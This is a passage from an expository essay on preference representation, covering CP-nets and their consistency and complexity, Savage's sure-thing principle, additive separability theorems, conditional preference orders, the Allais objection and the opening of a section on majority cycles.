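Each of these comparisons is between two outcomes that differ in a single attribute, so we can draw the outcomes as points and each comparison as an arrow from the worse outcome to the better one. For acyclic networks, Boutilier and colleagues prove that one outcome ranks above another in every ranking consistent with the comparisons if and only if a path of arrows leads from the second outcome to the first. If there is such a path, the order follows by transitivity. If there isn't, we can add the opposite comparison without creating a cycle, so some consistent ranking puts the second outcome above the first.

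In the two-course dinner, soup has no parents and is the only parent of wine. Starting from the worst dinner, vegetable soup with white wine, the diner can change the wine to red, then the soup to fish, then the wine back to white, improving the dinner each time. Only one ranking fits because this path visits all four dinners. In general, a consistent CP-net determines a single strict ranking exactly when some path of improving changes visits every outcome.

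Soup takes priority over wine in this ranking because the diner prefers fish soup even when it comes with red, the less preferred wine with fish. For the same reason, violating a preference about a parent variable is always worse than violating one preference about its child, all else being equal.

With a main course added, the same reasoning ranks eight dinners almost completely:

| Place | Main course | Soup | Wine |
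|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meat | fish | white |
| 2 | meat | fish | red |
| 3 | meat | vegetable | red |
| 4 or 5 | meat | vegetable | white |
| 4 or 5 | fish | vegetable | red |
| 6 | fish | vegetable | white |
| 7 | fish | fish | white |
| 8 | fish | fish | red |

The two dinners in the middle stay unranked. The main course outranks soup or wine alone, but the tables don't determine whether it outranks both together.

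The diner's tables would give a complete ranking if her preference for wine also depended on the main course, so that with fish she wanted white wine after vegetable soup and red after fish soup. A sequence of single improvements would then pass through all eight dinners. However, these tastes in wine are unusual, and she would have to state four preferences about it instead of two.

### Why one-way dependence causes no conflict

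Boutilier and colleagues prove by induction on the number of attributes that every acyclic CP-net is consistent. With one attribute, the table is already a ranking. Now suppose the claim holds for all networks with fewer than n attributes, and take an acyclic network with n attributes.

Because the network is acyclic, at least one attribute has no parents. Call one such attribute X, and let its table rank its values x₁, x₂ and so on, from best to worst. Fix X at x₁, and keep only the lines of the other tables that apply when X = x₁. This leaves an acyclic network with n − 1 attributes, so some ranking fits it. Do the same for each other value of X. Then stack the resulting rankings, placing every outcome with x₁ above every outcome with x₂, and so on.

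The stacked ranking satisfies every preference in the network. It satisfies preferences about X because outcomes with better values of X are in higher blocks. A preference about any other attribute compares two outcomes with the same value of X, so both are in the same block, which already ranks them correctly.

A ranking built like this is lexicographic, meaning that the first place where two outcomes differ decides their order, as with words in a dictionary. For the eight dinners, the proof puts all four meat dinners above all four fish dinners, so the meat dinner comes fourth and the fish dinner fifth, although the diner's statements don't require that order.

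There may also be several lexicographic completions. Wallace and Wilson (2009), in *Conditional lexicographic orders in constraint satisfaction problems*, show that if we list the attributes in any order that puts parents before their children, and compare outcomes by the first attribute where they differ, the resulting order keeps every comparison in the CP-net. For the buyer of the table, neither shape nor wood is a parent of the other, so we can list either first. Round pine beats square oak if we list shape first, but loses to it if we list wood first.

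A more direct argument also shows why the dependence has to run one way. Suppose a series of improving changes returned to its starting point. In an acyclic network, at least one of the changed attributes has parents that stayed fixed throughout. That attribute kept moving up a single ranking, so it can't have returned to its starting value.

*Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings* (2026) contains a parallel theorem for networks whose points are the items to rank rather than their attributes. If the network is acyclic, every possible set of answers to its pairwise comparisons fits at least one ranking. If it has a cycle, some sets of answers conflict and fit no ranking.

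### The sixteen cases with two attributes

With two yes/no attributes and no ties, we can check every case. We can draw the four outcomes as the corners of a square, where corners joined by a side differ in one attribute. A full set of tables specifies which end of each side is better, that is, which wine the diner prefers with each soup and which soup she prefers with each wine. Four sides with two directions each give 2⁴ = 16 sets of tables. Each of the 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes agrees with exactly one of these sets.

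The arrows can form four patterns:

- Three arrows follow one another through all four corners, and the remaining arrow goes straight from the first corner to the last. Any of the four sides can carry this remaining arrow, in either direction, which gives eight sets. Each fits one ranking.
- The arrows run from one corner to the opposite corner by two separate routes. Any corner can be the best, which gives four sets. The two corners in between have no path connecting them, so two rankings fit.
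- The arrows alternate, so that two opposite corners each beat both of their neighbours. There are two such sets. The two better corners can go in either order, and so can the two worse ones, so four rankings fit.
- The arrows all run the same way round the square. There are two such sets, and no ranking fits either of them.

| How the preferences depend on each other | Sets of tables | Rankings that fit each set | Rankings in total |
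|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute depends on the other | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Neither depends on the other | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Each depends on the other, consistently | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Each depends on the other, in a cycle | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One-way dependence therefore determines more of the ranking than independence does. The diner whose preference in wine depends on her soup has a complete ranking, but the buyer with separable tastes in tables does not.

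By the same count, the tables completely determine only eight of the 24 rankings. In their earlier paper, Boutilier and colleagues observe that a simple count rules out expressing every complete ranking with a CP-net, even a cyclic one. The shortfall is larger with three yes/no attributes. The outcomes form the corners of a cube with 12 edges, so there are 4,096 sets of tables for 40,320 rankings, or nearly ten rankings per set on average. With ten attributes, the tables directly compare 5,120 of the 523,776 pairs of outcomes, less than 1%. The other pairs can be ranked only through transitivity, which often leaves them unranked.

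The two consistent sets with mutual dependence describe ordinary tastes. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) give the example of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine. No acyclic CP-net represents these preferences. They also cite a result by Xia, Conitzer and Lang that, with yes/no attributes, only an exponentially small share of all rankings fit some acyclic CP-net.

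Boutilier and colleagues reply that they found it hard to think of reasonable cyclic networks in most domains, because a loop implies that all the attributes in it are equally important. They also suggest merging the attributes in a loop into one. This works for the diner, who could rank four combinations of main course and wine. But she would then be ranking whole combinations directly, which CP-nets were meant to help her avoid. Goldsmith and colleagues seem right not to exclude preferences for matching one thing to another, because they are so common.

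### Ties and missing comparisons

The consistency theorem assumes that the tables contain no ties. Suppose the diner likes both soups equally, whichever wine comes with them, but still wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Writing ∼ for a tie, her statements give:

fish with white ≻ fish with red ∼ vegetable with red ≻ vegetable with white ∼ fish with white

The first dinner is now better than itself, so no ranking fits these preferences, even though the graph is acyclic. The direct argument against cycles no longer applies, because the diner can switch soups and back without making the dinner worse, and improve the wine after each switch.

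Boutilier and colleagues use an example of the same form and conclude that someone with such conditional preferences can't be indifferent, everything else being equal. A diner who said she was indifferent between the soups probably meant that fish soup with white wine is as good as vegetable soup with red. If so, she only wants the wine to match the soup, and her preferences about the two depend on each other. A tie between two values leaves the network consistent if the preferences about every attribute that depends on them are the same under both.

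A missing comparison doesn't cause this problem. If the diner doesn't say which soup she prefers, her wine preferences give two separate comparisons, and six strict rankings fit both. Software that fills in missing preferences should therefore not treat them as indifference.

*Enriching a CP-Net by Asymmetric Merging* (Henckens, Mohajeri Parizi and Sileno, 2021) describes a method for filling gaps in one person's CP-net from another, such as that of a music broadcaster whose taste she likes, without overriding her own preferences. In one example, the user ranks three values a₁, a₂, a₃ in that order, and the other source ranks a new value above a₂ and a₃ but does not mention a₁. The method records the new value as tied with a₁, although neither source compared them. If her preferences over another attribute depended on which of the two she got, this tie could make the enriched network inconsistent.

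### Finding the best outcome and comparing two others

An acyclic CP-net has a single best outcome if all its tables are complete and strict. A procedure that Boutilier and colleagues call the forward sweep finds this outcome by going through the attributes, parents before children, and setting each one to its best value given the values already chosen for its parents. The time it takes grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

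The sweep works because we can start from any other outcome and make the same choices in the same order. Each step either improves the outcome or leaves it unchanged, and we always end at the same outcome, which therefore beats all the others. The sweep still works if someone has fixed some of the attributes in advance, because we can set only the rest.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses the sweep to display medical records without requiring a physician to rank complete layouts. In their example, the physician prefers to hide a set of CT images, to show an X-ray with its regions marked when the CT images are hidden, and to show a graph of muscle activity when the X-ray is marked. When a reader zooms in on one of the CT images, the program keeps that choice fixed and sweeps again. The X-ray then appears without the markings, beside a summary of the physician's notes.

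Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder. Suppose a man prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers, and wants a red shirt if they match and a white shirt if they don't. He then prefers a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt. We can show this by starting from the second outfit and improving the jacket to black, then improving the shirt to white, since the jacket and trousers no longer match. But a program that began by improving the trousers to black would never reach the first outfit, because changing them back to white would not be an improvement.

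A path may also have to change the same attribute several times. Boutilier and colleagues construct a chain of five yes/no attributes in which the only path between two particular outcomes takes nine changes. For a similar chain of 2k + 1 attributes, the number is (k + 1)². The difficulty of the search depends on the shape of the graph:

| Graph of a CP-net with yes/no attributes | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
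|---|---|
| Tree: each attribute has at most one parent, and there are no loops | Time grows with the square of the number of attributes |
| No loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, and a limit on the number of parents | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any graph, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Goldsmith and colleagues prove the last result in the table and show that deciding whether a CP-net is consistent is also PSPACE-complete.

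Their proof uses a connection with automated planning, in which a program searches for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. A line that ranks white wine above red with fish soup works like the action "if the soup is fish, change the wine from red to white." A path of improving changes is then a plan. Boutilier and colleagues used this connection to turn comparisons into planning problems. Goldsmith and colleagues did the reverse, turning planning problems, which were already known to be PSPACE-complete, into comparisons between outcomes.

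These are worst cases, and many applications don't need such comparisons. A shop ordering its products for a customer only has to avoid putting a worse product above a better one. Boutilier and colleagues show that, for an acyclic network, ordering m products with n attributes this way takes time proportional to nm². When the customer's statements leave two products uncompared, the shop can list either one first.

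Someone also has to obtain the tables. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies learners that use only questions about swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one attribute. With n yes/no attributes, there are 2^*n* − 1 swaps for which every pattern of answers fits some acyclic CP-net. For ten attributes, that is 1,023 swaps, and by a standard result in learning theory an exact learner may need at least 425 questions. This is far fewer than the roughly 8,800 needed for a complete ranking, but still more than most people would answer. Limiting how many parents an attribute can have greatly reduces the number of questions, so learning is more practical if people's preferences depend on only a few things at a time.

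### Adding what the tables leave out

One way to complete the order is to ask which attributes matter more. Brafman and Domshlak's TCP-nets add statements of relative importance to a CP-net, and these statements can themselves be conditional. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a traveller cares more about a better seat than a preferred airline when the flight is at night.

For the eight dinners, one statement is enough to complete the ranking. If the diner says that the main course matters more to her than the wine, the meat dinner takes fourth place. She can't say that the wine matters more in general, because with fish soup that would put a fish main course with white wine above meat with red, and her tables already imply the reverse. She could consistently say that the wine matters more when the soup is vegetable, and the fish dinner would then take fourth place.

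A lexicographic tree also ranks all the attributes by importance, and this ranking may vary from branch to branch. The traveller might look first at the time of the flight, then at the seat and the airline if it leaves at night, but at the airline and then the seat if it leaves by day. The preference between any two different flights depends on the first attribute in the tree on which they differ, so the ordering is total. *Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* (2024) cites work by Booth and colleagues in 2010 and by Bräuning and Hüllermeier in 2012 on learning such orders from examples.

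Conditional lexicographic orders are a simpler version, with one order of importance throughout. Wallace and Wilson point out that these orders make comparisons very easy, since a program only has to find the first attribute on which two outcomes differ. They also help when some combinations are impossible, such as when a restaurant has run out of white wine for one of its menus. If an available outcome is the best in a lexicographic completion, no other available outcome beats it in the original CP-net, because the completion would have kept any such preference.

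The price is that a lexicographic order allows no trade-offs. However much better one outcome is on the less important attributes, it loses if it is slightly worse on a more important one. Wallace and Wilson try to soften this by letting an important attribute depend on a less important one. Their holidaymaker cares most about the city and then about the season. He prefers Naples in spring and Helsinki in summer, and spring to summer. They rank the cities separately for each season, treat the best city for spring as equal to the best city for summer, and use the season to break ties:

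| Place | Wallace and Wilson's order | CP-net with the same tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naples in spring | Naples in spring |
| 2 | Helsinki in summer | Helsinki in spring |
| 3 | Helsinki in spring | Helsinki in summer |
| 4 | Naples in summer | Naples in summer |

Both rankings are complete and start from the same local statements, but they place Helsinki differently because they rest on different readings of those statements. In a CP-net, "spring is better than summer" applies to each city separately. Wallace and Wilson apply it only when the cities are equally good for their seasons, though they acknowledge that he might also reasonably put Helsinki in summer first.

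Assuming a lexicographic order also lets a program infer more preferences from fewer statements. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, describe a traveller choosing between the airlines KLM and LAN, day and night flights, and economy and business class. She prefers a daytime KLM flight in economy to a night-time KLM flight in business, which she likes at least as much as a daytime LAN flight in economy. If her order is lexicographic, the airline must come first in importance, so she also prefers a daytime LAN flight in economy to a night-time LAN flight in business. Wilson and George test the consistency of a fairly rich set of such statements in polynomial time. But the inference is reliable only if the order is lexicographic, which it is not for a traveller who would change airlines for a large enough saving.

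Researchers still have to choose between faithful and workable models. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, call CP-nets perhaps the most convincing of the earlier models, but less tractable, and use hierarchical models instead. These resemble lexicographic orders, except that one level can combine several attributes. A person deciding whom to save from a car accident, for example, might first compare the total number of people saved and, if the totals are equal, the number of children. An adult and a child can then offset each other at the first level, which a purely lexicographic order would not allow.

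*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) addresses which dependencies a person's preferences should have, given her beliefs about causes, whereas CP-nets and their numerical relatives record the dependencies her preferences do have. For example, if she values exercise only for its effect on her health, she should not care about exercise once her health is fixed. Fixing an attribute's parents in a CP-net makes the other attributes irrelevant to preferences about it, and fixing the attribute's effects does the same in the causal graph.

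Many current systems do not use conditional tables. According to *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), programs that learn what users want in problems with many combinations often score each feature separately and add the weighted scores. A weighted sum ranks every outcome and allows trade-offs, but in its simplest form it cannot represent the preferences of a diner whose choice of wine depends on the soup.

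## The view that separable preferences add up to one ranking

A sum of scores can represent many preferences, though not the diner's taste in wine. The main condition economists and statisticians have found is that every group of matters must be separable from the rest. If this and a few technical conditions hold, adding up one score for each matter reproduces the person's whole ranking. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of choice under uncertainty, published in 1954, on the same idea, with events in place of soups and wines.

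### Preference given an event

In Savage's theory, an agent chooses between acts. An act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. For example, going on a picnic leads to a pleasant afternoon in the dry states and a soaking in the wet ones. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. Savage assumes that the agent has a total ordering of all acts.

Savage's best-known example is a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage wrote that, except perhaps for the assumption of a complete ranking, no other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance", as Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) recall in *The Sure-Thing Principle*.

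The businessman's reasoning relies on preferences given that a particular candidate wins. Savage did not want to take such preferences as basic, because he would then have needed further postulates about knowledge and possibility. He defined them from the ranking of acts instead. Let *f*E*h* be the act that has the consequences of *f* if event E happens and those of *h* if it doesn't. Then *f* is at least as good as *g* given E if

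*f*E*h* ≽ *g*E*h*, for every act *h*

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". In other words, we make the two options identical outside E and look at which one the agent prefers overall.

This works only if the answer does not depend on what we put outside E. Savage's second postulate, P2, guarantees this by requiring that if *f*E*h* ≽ *g*E*h* for one act *h*, the same holds for every other. Most decision theorists now call P2 the sure-thing principle. *Great Expectations. Part I* points out that without P2, an agent with a complete ranking of acts may still have an incomplete ranking given some event.

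Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, constructs a ranking of this kind, which we can illustrate with a holiday. Suppose a coin toss may decide whether a traveller goes to the sea or the mountains, but she would rather know in advance so that she can pack. She therefore prefers any plan that sends her to the same place on heads and tails to any plan that doesn't. If tails would send her to the sea, she prefers the sea on heads too, but if tails would send her to the mountains, she prefers the mountains. Her preference on heads depends on the plan for tails, so she has no preference given heads alone.

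The traveller breaks P2 but not the businessman's rule, because she has no conditional preferences to which the rule could apply. Liu concludes that P2 is strictly stronger than the rule, while Baccelli and Hartmann prove that P2 is equivalent to a rule of reasoning case by case. The two results are compatible because Liu counts *f* as better given E only if it is better whatever happens outside E, whereas Baccelli and Hartmann's rule applies even if *f* is better with just one particular act filling in the rest. The election example supports Liu's weaker rule more directly than it supports P2. *On rereading Savage* (2021) also points out that the businessman compares only two acts, while P2 concerns four.

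### When one act wins in every case

Given P2, the businessman's conclusion takes two steps to prove. Suppose *f* is at least as good as *g* both given E and given not-E.

1. Start with *f* and change its consequences to those of *g* if E happens. Since *f* is at least as good as *g* given E, this cannot be an improvement, so *f* ≽ *g*E*f*.
2. Now change the remaining consequences to those of *g* as well. Since *f* is at least as good as *g* given not-E, this cannot be an improvement either, so *g*E*f* ≽ *g*.

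By transitivity, *f* ≽ *g*. With more than two events, we change the consequences one event at a time. Liu's version of the proof doesn't use completeness, so an agent with only a partial ordering can reason the same way.

This is as far as conditional orderings go on their own. If *f* is better given E but *g* is better given not-E, one of the two changes makes things worse and the other makes them better, and transitivity doesn't tell us which matters more. The person choosing between a picnic and a film is in this position. Suppose her utilities are as follows:

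| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 10 | 0 |
| Film | 6 | 6 |

If the probability of a dry afternoon is 0.5, the picnic has an expected utility of 5 and the film 6, so she should see the film. If the probability is 0.7, the picnic has an expected utility of 7, so she should go on the picnic. If a wet picnic were worth 3 instead of 0, the picnic would have an expected utility of 6.5 even at a probability of 0.5, so she should again choose it over the film. Her two conditional preferences are the same in all three cases.

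Savage's theory supplies the missing weights, but it derives them from her ranking of acts. He proves that a ranking that satisfies P1 (completeness and transitivity), P2 and four more postulates matches the order of expected utilities for some probabilities and some utility function. P2 alone is not enough for this, because even if we could represent the ranking by a sum with one term for each state, a term of 5 might stand for a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 10, or for 0.25 and 20. P3, one of the four additional postulates, requires the agent to rank consequences in the same way whatever event produces them, unless she treats the event as irrelevant. This helps separate how likely she thinks a state is from how much she cares about what happens in it.

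### Adding up attributes

Savage's condition also applies to choices without uncertainty. If we replace the states with attributes, P2 requires every group of attributes to be separable. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, describe the two conditions as mathematically identical and trace the version for attributes to work on consumer demand in the 1940s, before Savage's book.

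A group of attributes is separable if a person's ranking of its possible levels does not depend on the levels of the attributes outside the group. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives the example of a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle if she has none. Her preferences about cars and bicycles are therefore not separable from petrol.

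Gérard Debreu proved the central theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960. He assumes that the person has a complete and transitive ranking of all combinations and that this ranking is continuous, meaning that if one combination is strictly better than another, so is anything close enough to it. At least three attributes must matter to her, and every group of attributes must be separable. Her ranking then has the form

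u(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

where each v scores one attribute on its own. These scores are unique apart from their unit and their zero points. It therefore makes sense to say that an improvement in one attribute is worth twice as much as an improvement in another, which an ordinary ranking doesn't tell us. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) restates the theorem with the sure-thing principle as its separability condition.

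An attribute can be a whole group of goods. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) treats everything a person consumes as one attribute and each of her relationships with other people as a separate one. If at least three of these attributes matter to her, her utility is then the value of her consumption plus the value of each relationship.

With only two attributes, separability is not enough. Bergstrom's example is a consumer with the utility function

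U(x, y) = x + y + xy²

More of either good is always better, so each is separable from the other. But U gives (1, 1) and (3, 0) the same value, 3, and gives (3, 2) and (8, 1) the same value, 17. If an additive function represented this ranking, we could write the two ties as equations, add them together and cancel the terms that appear on both sides. The result would be that (1, 2) ties with (8, 0). Their values are actually 7 and 8, so no additive function represents the ranking. For two goods, additivity requires that cancelling in this way never gives a false result.

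Some utility functions that do not look additive can be turned into sums without changing the ranking. Bergstrom notes that 1 + x + y + xy equals (1 + x)(1 + y), and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Similarly, if no agent influences another, Stirling's joint function is a product of separate scores, and its logarithm is a sum provided none of the scores is zero. Multiplying the scores of people with independent preferences is therefore equivalent to adding a separate term for each person. This equivalence fails only when one person's scores depend on what another wants, because that person's factor then involves both people.

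### Overlapping groups

Checking that every group is separable would take a long time. Ten attributes have 1,022 groups, not counting the empty group and the full set. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that far fewer checks are enough if the groups overlap. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, states the theorem and extends it to preferences over lotteries. Suppose two separable groups share some attributes and neither contains the other. Then the following groups are separable too:

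- all the attributes in either group
- the attributes they share
- the attributes in one group but not the other, taken for each group separately or for both together

Suppose someone choosing a flat has separable preferences over rent and location together, and over location and size together. Then rent, location and size are each separable, and so are rent and size together. If there are ten attributes and the nine neighbouring pairs are each separable, the same reasoning shows that all 1,022 groups containing some but not all of the attributes are separable. Keeney suggests applying this to projects with several effects over time, such as cost and pollution in each of several periods. A planner may find it natural to treat all the costs as one group and everything that happens in the first period as another. These groups overlap in the first period's cost.

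*Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails because the overlapping groups satisfy only a weaker, non-strict form of separability. According to *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities*, without the assumption that the attributes always matter, it is still safe to combine two overlapping groups but not to subtract one from the other.

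### Analysing a ranking and constructing one

Debreu and Gorman both start with a complete ranking of all combinations. Savage starts with a complete ranking of acts, and Baccelli and Hartmann, who keep his assumption throughout, call it a major restriction. So the theorems mostly establish when an existing ranking breaks down into separate parts, rather than how someone who has only the parts can find the ranking.

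Suppose the buyer who prefers round tables to square ones and oak to pine also prefers cheap tables to expensive ones. These three preferences, each with everything else equal, fit 48 strict rankings of the eight possible tables. If we also require every group of attributes to be separable, only 12 remain. We could identify the right one by asking which attribute matters most to her, which comes second, and whether the most important one outweighs the other two together. Separability considerably reduces the number of questions, but her answers would still add information about trade-offs that her three original preferences don't contain.

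In practice, this reduction is the main constructive use of the theorems. Keeney observes that a utility function is easier to assess when the analyst can identify more independence conditions. The analyst can score the attributes separately, ask about a modest number of trade-offs, and calculate the rest of the ranking. The resulting ranking is only as reliable as the assumption of separability, which the analyst will have tested on a few cases at most.

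A complete ranking can sometimes be assembled from small regions. Suppose a person's ranking is always additive among outcomes close to one another. Since the scores are unique up to scale, we can choose matching scales wherever two regions overlap and extend the scores from region to region. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, show that this works if every combination of attributes is possible, but can fail if some are not. In one of their examples, adding the two coordinates gives the correct ranking around every point. The points (−1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.4) both have a total of 0.2, yet the person is not indifferent between them. Because of the available region's shape, no unbroken path of equally good outcomes links the two points, so the local scores do not constrain how they compare.

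*A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) describes a different failure. A player's ranking is additive over the other players' actions when her own action is below a certain threshold, and separately when it is above. The scores of outcomes below the threshold rise without limit as her action approaches it, but she prefers every outcome above the threshold to every outcome below it. No finite score is high enough for the outcomes above, so no single additive function can represent her ranking across both regions.

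### Taking conditional preferences as basic

Savage derived conditional preferences from unconditional ones. In *Conditioning and Aggregation of Preferences*, Skiadas (1997) reverses the order. He begins with a person's preferences among acts given each event, and combines the conditional utilities into an unconditional utility. In an earlier version from 1991, he calls the function that combines them an aggregator. It takes the utilities of an act given more detailed information and returns its utility given less detailed information, and it need not be a sum. He then finds conditions under which it is a sum, using the same body of theory as Debreu's theorem. In *Subjective Probability under Additive Aggregation of Conditional Preferences* (1997), he also derives unique probabilities under which the utility of an act is the expected value of its conditional utilities.

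Skiadas can do this without Savage's separability because he leaves consequences out of the basic theory. A woman who wins £10 in a lottery may be pleased if £10 was the top prize and disappointed if the top prize was £10,000. Her attitude to a ticket that wins £10 therefore depends on what else it could have paid. Savage's definition excludes this dependence by making the two options identical outside the event. Skiadas compares whole acts even when conditioning on an event, so he can model disappointment and regret.

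Skiadas's theory comes closer than Savage's to constructing a global ranking from conditional ones, but it requires the agent to start with a total ordering of all acts for every event. Drapeau and Jamneshan (2018), in *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations*, calculate that if her information arrives in five steps with two possibilities at each, she needs 4,294,967,296 total orderings. One of these is her unconditional ranking, which is her ranking given the event that is certain to happen. Skiadas explains how this ranking must fit with the others, but he doesn't show how someone who lacks it could work it out from simpler preferences.

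Drapeau and Jamneshan use a single ordering and allow it to be incomplete. They imagine someone deciding whether to go for a walk or visit a museum on a Sunday a month from now. She can't say which she prefers because she doesn't know what the weather will be. She prefers the walk if it is sunny and the museum if it isn't.

They make three main assumptions about how her ordering depends on information. If she prefers the walk given some event, she also prefers it given any more specific event. If she prefers the walk given each of two events, she prefers it given that at least one of them happens. And for any two acts, there is some event, possibly a very specific one, given which she can compare them. This last assumption, local completeness, replaces the usual requirement that she can compare everything in advance. In one of their illustrations, the event is a sunny day with humidity between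 15 and 20% and wind below 10 km/h.

These assumptions imply that any two acts divide the possible states into those where the acts tie, those where the first is better, and those where the second is better. In the example, the walk is better in the sunny states, the museum is better in all the others, and there are no ties.

If we add plans that depend on the weather, she has four options. Walking if it is sunny and visiting the museum otherwise is the best, and doing the opposite is the worst. Always walking and always visiting the museum come in between, and she can't compare them with each other. Her conditional preferences therefore rank five of the six pairs, but not the pair she was asked about.

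Drapeau and Jamneshan also represent such orderings with numbers, but they give each act a number for every state instead of one number overall. One act is at least as good as another if its number is at least as high in almost every state. This describes the walker's preferences accurately and is all she needs if she can decide on the morning itself. If she has to buy a museum ticket a month ahead, she needs to weigh sunny days against cloudy ones, and the theory by design provides no way to do that.

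### Events the agent has ruled out

Savage's definition has a further gap when an agent gives an event a probability of zero. If she maximises expected utility, she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only if that event happens. By Savage's definition, she is then indifferent between all acts given the event, even if one brings a large prize and another a heavy loss. But if the event happened, she would clearly prefer the prize, and her earlier choices could not have revealed that preference.

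The game theorist Roger Myerson dealt with this by taking the whole collection of conditional preferences as given. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, objects that we cannot observe what someone would choose under both of two mutually exclusive events. The objection seems to apply to Skiadas's collection of rankings too. Siniscalchi weakens expected utility just enough to recover conditional preferences from choices made in advance.

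Siniscalchi imagines a car manufacturer, perhaps in the early 2000s, deciding whether to research battery-powered cars, fuel-cell cars or neither. The firm is virtually certain that neither technology will work, so if research costs it anything, it does none, however large the potential profit. But if a subsidy covers the whole cost, the firm would rather research one of the technologies than do nothing, because it has nothing to lose. Siniscalchi calls such unlikely successes implausible events, which have zero probability but still break ties. The firm can therefore have a strict preference in advance between plans that differ only if batteries turn out to work, and this preference reveals what it would want in that event.

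Siniscalchi compares two plans by giving the implausible events tiny positive probabilities that shrink towards zero. Many ways of doing this agree with the firm's conditional beliefs. The firm strictly prefers one plan to the other only if it eventually has the higher expected utility under all of them.

The resulting ordering can be incomplete. Suppose the firm believes that if batteries work, fuel cells don't, and that if fuel cells work, batteries don't. These beliefs don't determine which technology is more likely to succeed, so the firm cannot rank a bet on batteries against a bet on fuel cells, even if the battery bet pays a thousand times as much. Suppose instead it believes that if batteries work, there is an even chance that fuel cells do too, and that if fuel cells work, batteries certainly do. Fuel cells then work in half of the cases in which batteries do, and in no others, so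 batteries must be twice as likely to work. If the two technologies would be equally profitable, the firm prefers to research batteries.

The agent's conditional beliefs settle this comparison because the two events overlap, which puts them on a common scale. Siniscalchi proves that his ordering ranks only the pairs that his basic axioms and the agent's conditional beliefs and utilities require it to rank. Other orderings that satisfy the same axioms rank more pairs by adding judgements about relative likelihood that the agent's conditional beliefs don't contain.

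### The Allais objection

The French economist Maurice Allais raised the best-known objection to the sure-thing principle in the early 1950s. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and compare four gambles:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
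| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost equal and D's prize is much larger. But A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C has no definite preference given that one of the first eleven tickets comes up, because their preference depends on what the other 89 would have paid.

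Savage replied that the pattern is a mistake. He admitted that he had felt the same preferences at first. After arranging the gambles by ticket, as in the table, he saw that tickets 12–100 made no difference to either choice, and he changed his mind about C and D. Paul Samuelson argued that they should make no difference because the outcomes of a gamble are mutually exclusive. Fishburn and Wakker report that he came to accept the principle after "much brooding" on this fact. Soup and wine can go well or badly together because the diner has both, whereas a gambler draws only one ticket and so never has two outcomes that could go well or badly together.

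This is a good reason to treat events differently from goods, but it doesn't fully answer Allais. A person who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows she gave up a certain million. She may reasonably want to avoid the regret, which she would hardly feel under D. A defender of P2 can count the regret as part of the consequence, so that "nothing" under B is worse than "nothing" under D. The usual preferences then no longer violate P2. But the more we build into consequences this way, the fewer choices P2 rules out, and the less it helps us infer one preference from another.

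Fishburn and Wakker refer to widespread demonstrations that the principle fails to predict people's choices, but they add that economists developed most of the alternative theories to describe how people choose rather than to recommend how they should.

People who violate P2 for some events may still satisfy it for others. Denti and Pomatto (2024), in *On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle*, prove that, for a broad class of rankings, if P2 holds for certain events, it also holds for any event built from them with "not", "and" and "or". For all these events, the agent's conditional preferences are well defined, and she can safely reason case by case as the businessman did.

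## The view that groups cannot in general have such a ranking

Debreu and Savage both start with a person who has already ranked everything. We can't start that way with a group, because even if every member has a complete ranking, someone still has to combine the members' rankings into one. Social choice theory, which studies how groups can decide based on their members' views, is best known for proofs that no method of combining rankings satisfies certain short lists of reasonable conditions.

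### The majority cycle

Three friends are choosing a holiday, and each has a complete ranking of the options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | sea | mountains | city |
| Ben | mountains | city | sea |
| Cleo | city | sea | mountains |

They decide to vote on two destinations at a time. Ana and Cleo prefer the sea to the mountains, Ana and Ben prefer the mountains to the city, and Ben and Cleo prefer the city to the sea. Each friend's preferences are transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever destination they choose, two of the three friends would rather go to one of the others.

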